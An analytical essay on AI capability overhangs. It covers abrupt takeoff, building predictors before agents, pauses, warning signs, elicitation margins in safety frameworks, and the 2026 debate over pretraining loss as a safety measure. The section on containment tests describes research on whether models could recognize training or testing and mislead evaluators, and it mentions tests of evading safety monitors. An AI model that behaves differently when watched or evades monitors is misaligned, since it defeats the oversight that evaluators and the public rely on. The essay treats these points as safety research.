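*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) gives the most detailed recent defense of an abrupt rise. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects superintelligence (AI much better than people in essentially all fields) to come from a new kind of learning algorithm, not from language models. His main evidence is the human cortex, a fairly uniform learning system that enabled people to invent farming, science and rockets, though nobody has yet worked out how it does this.

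Byrnes guesses that once such an algorithm does anything impressive that language models can't, reaching superintelligence would take up to 30 person-years of further research and at most two years of calendar time. Training it might require only about as much computing power as one consumer graphics card provides. The rise would be abrupt even if the AI did not improve itself.

Byrnes answers the objection that weaker versions come first by arguing that capabilities would rise gradually only if some bottleneck were slow to remove. The bottleneck can't be a single ingredient that would bring a large, easy gain, because developers would add that early. It would have to leave the new AI impressive but keep it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, and Byrnes can't see what would do that. If researchers did get stuck, they could consult some 100,000 papers on how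 the brain works, which Byrnes calls a "neuroscience overhang".

Several bottlenecks could limit a planner attached to a predictor. Someone has to supply reliable judgments of partial progress on long tasks, evidence about actions that nobody has recorded, and ways to check open-ended work. No planner can speed up all of this in fields where a single trial takes months. Even if intelligence has a simple core, that core might consist of several insights that researchers find years apart, each of which improves AI somewhat.

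Byrnes concedes that very profitable breakthroughs rarely arrive long after they become possible. His examples of such delays include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. He also points to causal inference, which confused researchers for decades until Judea Pearl and others set out a simple framework.

If Byrnes is right, it matters little whether developers build text predictors before their planners, because the dangerous jump would come from a different algorithm. His argument therefore supports an abrupt jump in general more than the claim that building the predictor first causes one. He also expects a deliberate effort to make the rise in capability more gradual to gain months at best, and only if one group had a large lead and kept its algorithm secret.

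### Is a larger jump worse?

A strong predictor would be useful before strong agents exist. Governments could use it to predict how a new law would work or how likely an accident is. Safety researchers could use it to look for flaws in their designs, and operators could use it to check weaker agents' plans. Richens and colleagues list several safety methods that depend on an accurate predictive model, including verifying plans before an agent carries them out, exploring safely and predicting how people will respond.

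In the simple model, joint development gives no such lead time, because predictors and agents reach each level on the same day. If developers leave the planner at level 1 until year 8, people have a level-4 predictor for four years before any agent reaches that level. But by then the predictor is at level 8, so a quick catch-up takes agents through seven years of progress. If that takes six months, agents spend less than a month at each level, and a legislature that needs a year to pass a law could not respond to any level in time.

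Agents are easiest to check while the predictor is well ahead of them. A level-8 predictor has a wide margin over the level-1 agents it supervises, but that margin disappears once the planner brings the agents to level 8 too. This favors raising the planner in steps, for instance to level 2, then to level 3 after a year of study. Predictor-first development would then keep much of its benefit, and each jump would be smaller. The stepwise approach would work only while the operator controlled the predictor, since a thief or a competitor with access to it could skip the steps.

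Some of the benefits don't require building the predictor first. Richens and colleagues proved that a world model can be extracted from any sufficiently capable agent, and people could use that model to check the agent's plans. The extracted model would improve as the agent did. But they have demonstrated the extraction only in a small artificial environment with 20 states and five actions, and the model would be available only once the agent existed, not years earlier.

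Whether the larger jump is worse depends largely on how people use the years before it. If they use the predictor to solve safety problems and prepare institutions, they could be better off with a short transition than with a long one they enter unprepared. If they use it mainly for commercial forecasts, they lose years of experience with weak agents and gain little safety.

### Does pausing AI build up an overhang?

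A related dispute is whether pausing AI development would make later progress more abrupt. OpenAI argued in 2023 that the safest course was for powerful AI to arrive soon but improve gradually, partly because waiting would let unused computing power accumulate. In *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, writers outside OpenAI tried to state the best case for this view and found it stronger than they had expected.

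The size of the effect depends on what continues during the pause. Suppose the price of computing power halves every two years, while the largest training runs had been growing tenfold every two years because developers were also spending more. After a two-year pause, the same budget buys twice as much computing power, which equals about seven months of the earlier growth. If developers kept saving money and buying chips during the pause, they could immediately train with ten times as much computing power, which would bring them back to the old trend but not beyond it. The sudden return could still surprise people, and researchers might also have found better algorithms during the pause that nobody had tried on a large scale.

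*The Agency Overhang* proposed a pause on training larger models, which would keep the gap between predictors and agents from growing. Such a pause could reduce the capability overhang but increase the hardware overhang, so people who disagree about whether a pause "creates an overhang" can both be right if they mean different kinds.

Rules that cover only one of the two parts change the gap most. Suppose the predictor is at level 4 and the planner at level 1, and each gains one level a year unless a rule stops it. After two years, the simple model gives these results:

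| Rule | Predictor | Planner | Agents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Limits on agents only | 6 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Limits on predictors only | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Limits on both | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Limiting only agents keeps them weak while the rule holds, but leaves the widest gap if the rule ends or somebody breaks it. A law that restricted autonomous AI but exempted systems that only answer questions would have this effect. Limiting only predictors nearly closes the gap, but agents are stronger during the two years. Lawmakers who restrict agents could avoid widening the gap by also limiting how far predictors may advance, or by allowing closely supervised experiments to measure how much a planner would add.

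### When each side is right

Building the predictor first makes the later jump larger if predictors improve for several years while agents everywhere do not, and if a good planner takes much less time to build than the gap took to form. If the planner takes six months, for example, the gap exceeds that time by three years only when the best agents anywhere are three and a half years behind the predictor. The predictor must also represent what actions change, and it must be easy to check whether a plan is working during the task. If developers improve the predictor with the resources they save on planners, the jump can make agents more capable than they would have been had the two been developed together.

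Christiano's side is right if many developers have access to strong predictors and want agents, because they will attach weak planners early and the best agents will stay close behind the best predictors. It is also right if planning is the hard part, because agents can then improve only as fast as people find better planners. Even then, agents may suddenly start to succeed at tasks that require a minimum level of ability.

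Most developers now build agents as fast as they can, so one laboratory withholding planners would hardly change the frontier. The overhang would be much more dangerous if a worldwide limit on agents let predictors keep improving for years before somebody broke it.

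## Warning signs, and what they show at the end of 2026

Regulators who limited agents but let predictors keep improving would need to know how much agent capability was building up. They couldn't learn this from the agents in use, which would stay weak however good the predictors became. Six other signs could give some warning, but all of them can mislead.

### Prediction error over long rollouts

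Developers can give an action-conditioned model an opening scene and a recorded series of actions, have it predict many steps ahead, and measure how far its predictions stray from what happened. The warning sign is that this error nears the level at which agents first solved a task in smaller experiments. A planner fails until prediction errors are small enough for its horizon, so the error should approach that level before any agent succeeds. Zholus and colleagues, whose RoboJEPA models showed such thresholds, consider the error a reliable proxy for tests on real robots.

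How much notice a warning gives depends on how fast the error falls. Suppose a task becomes solvable at an error of 0.20 and the best model is now at 0.24. If the error falls by 0.01 a year, the warning comes four years before the task becomes solvable. If progress speeds up sevenfold, as it did on one measure of text prediction in 2026, the warning comes only seven months before.

The choice of curve also matters. Zholus and colleagues fitted several curves to their smaller models, including an ordinary power law (E + A × C^a) and the version they adopted, in which the exponent changes. The table shows the prediction errors for the simulated kitchen, calculated from their published constants.

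| Training compute (operations) | Ordinary power law | Changing exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 0.201 | 0.203 |
| 10^24 | 0.153 | 0.175 |
| Unlimited | 0.075 | 0.171 |

The two curves nearly agree at 10^22 operations, but a task that needs an error of 0.16 or less would become solvable before 10^24 operations on the first curve and never on the second. The second curve predicted the two largest models' errors two to three times more accurately, which is a good reason to prefer it. However, its prediction that the task would never become solvable applies only to one way of training, because longer training rollouts lowered the error that would remain with unlimited compute.

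A model can also have a low average error without using actions, as happened in Strohm and colleagues' scenes where little moved. Evaluators can check for this by shuffling the actions and repeating the test. If the error barely rises, the model isn't using the actions.

### Gains from more search on the same model

Evaluators can also hold a model fixed and measure how much results improve as a simple planner compares more plans. If each new model gains more than the last from the same increase in search, the models are getting better at identifying the rare plan that works.

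Take the example in which 2 percent of proposed plans succeed. Suppose the predictor approves every good plan and a share f of the bad ones, and the planner carries out one approved plan at random. If g is the share of good plans and N the number proposed,

P(success) = [1 − ((1 − g)(1 − f))^N] × g/(g + f(1 − g))

The first factor is the chance that the predictor approves at least one plan, and the second is the chance that an approved plan works.

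| Bad plans wrongly approved | 1 plan | 10 plans | 100 plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 8% | 9% |
| 5% | 2% | 15% | 29% |
| 1% | 2% | 18% | 64% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 18% | 84% |

An agent that always tries its first plan would show no progress from the top row to the bottom, and one that searches ten plans would show none after the third row. The search over 100 plans shows the improvement.

Anyone who can pay for the search could already use the ability this sign measures, so it gives advance warning only while the cost keeps people away. If running costs halve every year, then in a little under seven years 100 attempts will cost as much as one does now, but a wealthy developer doesn't have to wait. On many reasoning tests, language models have raised their scores from about 20 to about 80 percent by using 100 times more computation per answer.

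A flat curve is weak evidence of safety, because the proposals may all be alike, or the model may have learned to plan inside its answers, leaving little for an external planner to add. A steep curve can overstate the risk if it depends on an automatic checker that is available in the test but not in real work.

### Small agents under containment

Developers can estimate what a planner would add to their largest predictor by attaching one to a series of smaller predictors in closed environments and extrapolating the results. RoboJEPA is nearly a template for this. Zholus and colleagues ran more than 50,000 trials across two robot platforms, and they recommend first building tests for the abilities of interest, then estimating the minimum compute each one needs.

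If the test models use a hundredth of the largest model's compute, and compute grows tenfold every two years, the tests can run four years before the largest model is trained. They give no advance warning if a developer trains the small and large models in the same month.

Scores of zero are hard to extrapolate from. No RoboJEPA model pushed an object successfully until about 10^22 operations, so a curve fitted to the smaller models' scores would have predicted continued failure. Partial credit helps because it also measures progress in failed attempts. On the real robot, the four-billion-parameter model lifted and held the object in only 30 percent of attempts, but its average progress through the task was 54 percent. The eight-billion-parameter model succeeded in 50 percent of attempts.

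Compute is also an unreliable measure for comparing models, because training methods improve. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, far less than outsiders had estimated. Extrapolating from older models would have overestimated the compute needed to reach these models' abilities.

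Agents might also behave differently in a test than they would outside it. Researchers at LawZero masked or added noise to parts of language models' internal activity while the models processed a particular sentence. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Developers have used similar masking during training, so the researchers discuss whether a model could use it to recognize that it is being trained. A model that recognized that it was contained could likewise mislead evaluators about what it would do outside.

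Running these tests also makes it harder to delay agents, because it requires developers to build planners. What they learn shortens the time that they, or anyone who copies their work, would need to attach a planner to the largest predictor.

### Answering questions and doing the task

Researchers can ask a model whether certain actions would achieve a goal, then have an agent built on the same model attempt the task. If the model's answers improve year after year but the agent's performance doesn't, the model is gaining knowledge that no planner uses. This sign could appear years before a planner uses that knowledge, as it might have for language models between 2020 and 2025.

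Plain accuracy is a poor measure of the answers. When only 2 percent of plans work, a model that rejects every plan is right 98 percent of the time and useless to a planner. A better test pairs a plan that works with one that fails and counts how often the model picks the right one. Guessing gives 50 percent, so

answer score = 100 × (accuracy − 50)/50

A model that picks correctly 90 percent of the time scores 80. If an agent built on it completes 20 percent of the tasks, the gap is 60 points. The overhang may be much smaller, because planning also requires a way to generate a plan that works. The model may also recognize plans from its training data without being able to judge new ones.

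How much agents can do is hard to measure in real jobs. METR (2026) collected estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic reported that its Mythos model had increased the lines of code its staff merged eightfold, but self-reported productivity rose only about fourfold in Anthropic's data and twofold in METR's. METR advises caution with all these figures. An evaluator who counted lines of code could wrongly conclude that agents were already making full use of what the model knows, when much of the work still depended on people.

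### Cheaper attachment and wider access

Another sign is a fall in the amount of action data or fine-tuning needed to reach a given success rate. A better predictor has already learned more of what the labeled examples would teach, so this amount should fall before somebody builds a strong agent. The sign stops giving advance warning once anyone who wants to build such an agent can afford the data and fine-tuning.

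To find out whether new predictors need less action data, researchers would have to measure the minimum hours each one needs with the same robot, task and target success rate. Totals from different projects don't show this trend. V-JEPA 2 needed less than 62 hours of action data for its robot arms. RoboJEPA used more than 100 times as much, but it covered 12 types of robot and worked without intermediate goal images. Two large groups of recordings supplied about 81 percent of RoboJEPA's action data, while Droid, which matches the setup in the real-robot tests, supplied only 138 hours, or 2 percent.

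The release or theft of a strong predictor's weights gives the least warning. The predictor can support the same planning as before, but its operator can no longer stop others from attaching a planner to it. Someone with the weights could try a question loop the same day, though reinforcement learning would take longer.

A theft may go undetected, and a stolen model matters less if equally good ones are already public. A release can also reduce uncertainty, because weak agents then appear in public and outsiders can measure the gap. Zholus and colleagues released all the RoboJEPA models and the code to train them and run them on robots.

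### Room for later elicitation

A safety test of a finished model finds only the abilities that the evaluators manage to draw out. Developers' safety frameworks, which set out when a model needs stronger protections, therefore have to leave room for elicitation to improve before the next test. If better elicitation adds r points a month to the score and the tests are t months apart, the measured score should stay at least r × t below the dangerous level. For example, if the dangerous level is 60, the measured score is 45 and elicitation adds 2 points a month, a six-month interval is safe because the score would reach 57, but a ten-month interval would let it reach 65.

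Frameworks from 2024 set numerical thresholds for reassessing models. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for a full new assessment when a model had four times the effective compute of the last one assessed, or when six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. Google DeepMind's May 2024 framework aimed for a test at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Both companies have since revised their frameworks, so these figures illustrate the method but may not match current commitments.

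A single inexpensive addition could use up this fourfold margin. On the tasks where they helped, most of the inexpensive additions that Davidson and colleagues studied in 2023 improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have.

In a survey of Anthropic staff that METR cites, 4 of 18 respondents thought that three months of work on scaffolds could make Mythos Preview able to replace an entry-level researcher. If those four were right, the model had an overhang that tests with its existing scaffolds would miss. METR considers the survey useful but hard to turn into a measure of how much AI speeds up research.

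Outside evaluators may draw out less of a model's full ability than the developer's own staff can. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the release of that Anthropic model, inferred that the UK's AI Safety Institute had received only shallow access to it. The post warned that users with more time and later techniques might draw out dangerous abilities that such an evaluation missed. By contrast, Google DeepMind had let its outside testers turn safety filters down or off.

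Retesting protects people only if the developer can still act on a bad result. Once the weights are public, nobody can withdraw the model, so the original margin has to cover every later improvement in elicitation.

### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed tracking the predictor itself. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most AI methods harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. OpenAI's chief scientist therefore wants developers to compare their models by perplexity and use it in shared safety standards. For a text of N tokens,

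perplexity = exp[−(1/N) × Σ ln p(correct token)]

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. The logarithm of perplexity is the pretraining loss, so lower values of either mean better prediction.

Under the plan described in Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), each laboratory could adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. It would cross a limit only after its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI published on November 30, also called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), in a commentary on the OpenAI piece, dismissed limits that evolve as a fancy way of having none.

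#### What OpenAI's figures show

Pachocki published the loss of 13 base models, measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the models hadn't trained on. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gives to the correct token was rising by 2 percent a year and is now rising by 17 percent a year.

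The loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes that almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from training after pretraining. The sample is small. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspects that the recent steepening is an artifact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this. Scores from different companies aren't comparable because their models divide text into different tokens and train on different data.

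#### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 with Anthropic's own loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. The table gives Kaplan's figures for OpenAI models, as Faisal reports them. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

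| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 at nearly the same loss. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a minimum for a model's capabilities but no maximum.

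Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on Epoch's index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* credits reinforcement learning on already trained predictors with large gains in reasoning and in the ability to pursue goals. OpenAI's loss was falling slowly at the time, so a regulator who watched only loss would have missed the faster growth in agents' abilities.

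Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining could push developers toward smaller predictors with heavier reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports another point from Kaplan's reply, that developers could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Such a limit would probably shrink the overhang at first by holding predictors back while planners caught up. But agents would become stronger in the process, and the new training methods could suddenly improve predictors when the limit rose.

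#### Why loss can't show an overhang

A predictor's loss doesn't measure how good an agent it could soon support, or how good the best agent built on it so far is. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and 11 months later o3 scored 22 points higher at the same loss. If the training that produced o3 was already within reach in 2024, predictors of that quality had an overhang of at least 22 points that year. Developers had closed that 22-point gap by the time o3 came out, but the loss was still about 0.90.

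Loss is more informative when combined with a capability score. GPT-4.5's low loss and modest score suggest that it had unused ability. If reasoning training had added the same 22 points, GPT-4.5 would have scored 159, but the published figures can't show whether the gain would have been that large.

Kaplan proposes replacing a single limit on loss with three measures: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether models can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research. The capability score would measure how good existing agents are, but estimating the overhang would still require trying better planners on the same predictor. Kaplan also wants outside auditors to work inside the laboratories, where they could run such tests on unreleased models.

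### Language models at the end of 2026

On software tasks with checkable answers, any overhang in language models is probably small compared with the progress of the past three years. Developers train each new predictor to act as soon as they can, and METR's time horizons, which measure models by how long the tasks they can complete take people, have reached about a working week. Kinniment and colleagues warn that these abilities are becoming harder to measure, so a sudden gain could be hard to tell apart from a flaw in the tests.

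Predictors have started to improve quickly again, though. On the trend that Cotra and colleagues fitted, OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.12 between February and November 2026, after falling by about 0.07 over the previous three years. Each new base model gives existing training methods more capability to draw out, and the gap will widen if those methods can't keep up. METR's time horizons grew rapidly in the same months, which suggests the methods have kept up so far.

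The models that predict best are not public. Mowshowitz notes that loss improved again from GPT-6.2 to OpenAI's next internal model, and the lowest loss on Anthropic's curve also belongs to a model that only its own staff use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that laboratories wait a set number of days after training before they use such models for AI research. Auditors could use that time to test the models with planners that the developer hadn't tried.

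Ramez Naam's analysis of company data suggests that agents do much worse on hard-to-check work than METR's chart implies. This is a gap between two kinds of task, and at most part of it is an overhang. Evidence that the same models can reliably tell good plans for this work from bad ones would suggest that better planners could close some of the gap.

### Physical world models and robots

RoboJEPA, which Meta's researchers published in October 2026, gives the clearest numbers for physical world models. The eight-billion-parameter version averaged 48 percent success across grasping, lifting and placing. The imitation policy π0.5 averaged only 19 percent but was much better than RoboJEPA at placing. A short program that used π0.5 for placing and RoboJEPA for the other two tasks would average about 57 percent, a small overhang of 9 points that needs no new model.

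Some evidence suggests that better planners could add more. The larger models' rollouts show a gripper touching objects and cloth folding, while smaller models blur these events. The planner's search settings were fixed, so the experiments don't show how much a wider search would add. Planning several steps ahead with the largest model takes several seconds on multiple graphics processors. A policy trained on the model's simulated rollouts could act without that delay.

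Other evidence counts against a large hidden gap. RoboJEPA's prediction error is close to the minimum for its data and training method, yet the robot fails at most attempts to place an object. Wang and colleagues found that world models fall well short of ordinary simulators at reproducing the long sequences of events that planners need for long tasks. Researchers have also given this problem less attention than control. Controllability was a main contribution of 62.5 percent of the 200 works Wang and colleagues reviewed, compared with 40 percent for stability and 17 percent for physics.

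These shares measure research effort, not success. The survey also left out video generators that accept no actions or similar controls, so it can't show how much ability has built up in passive predictors.

Developers are attaching agents to many physical world models as they build them. Nvidia's Cosmos Policy, for example, combines video prediction and action choice in one system. This makes an overhang less likely to grow unnoticed, but some companies publish little about their models. Google DeepMind has described Genie 2 and Genie 3, which generate interactive worlds, only in technical reports and blog posts. Outsiders can look for an overhang much more easily in RoboJEPA, because they can download it and try a better planner on it.

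### Scientist AI

No one can yet measure the overhang of a Scientist AI. LawZero is still testing components, so there is no full-strength predictor or agent built on one. LawZero's published experiment on masking and noise used ordinary language models.

LawZero describes a design in which a generator proposes ideas and a neutral estimator checks them. A planner needs proposals and a way to judge them, so someone misusing the system might have to add only a goal and a loop to turn it into a planner. The training meant to keep the estimator from acquiring goals wouldn't make its answers less useful to a planner.

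LawZero could start measuring the gap with its first small Predictor by attaching a question loop to it in a closed simulation, giving an ordinary language model of similar size the same loop, and comparing how many tasks each completes. If the Predictor's agent did better, the training that makes the Predictor a more trustworthy forecaster would also make it easier to turn into an agent. Repeating the comparison with each larger version would show how fast the difference was growing while the agents were still weak.
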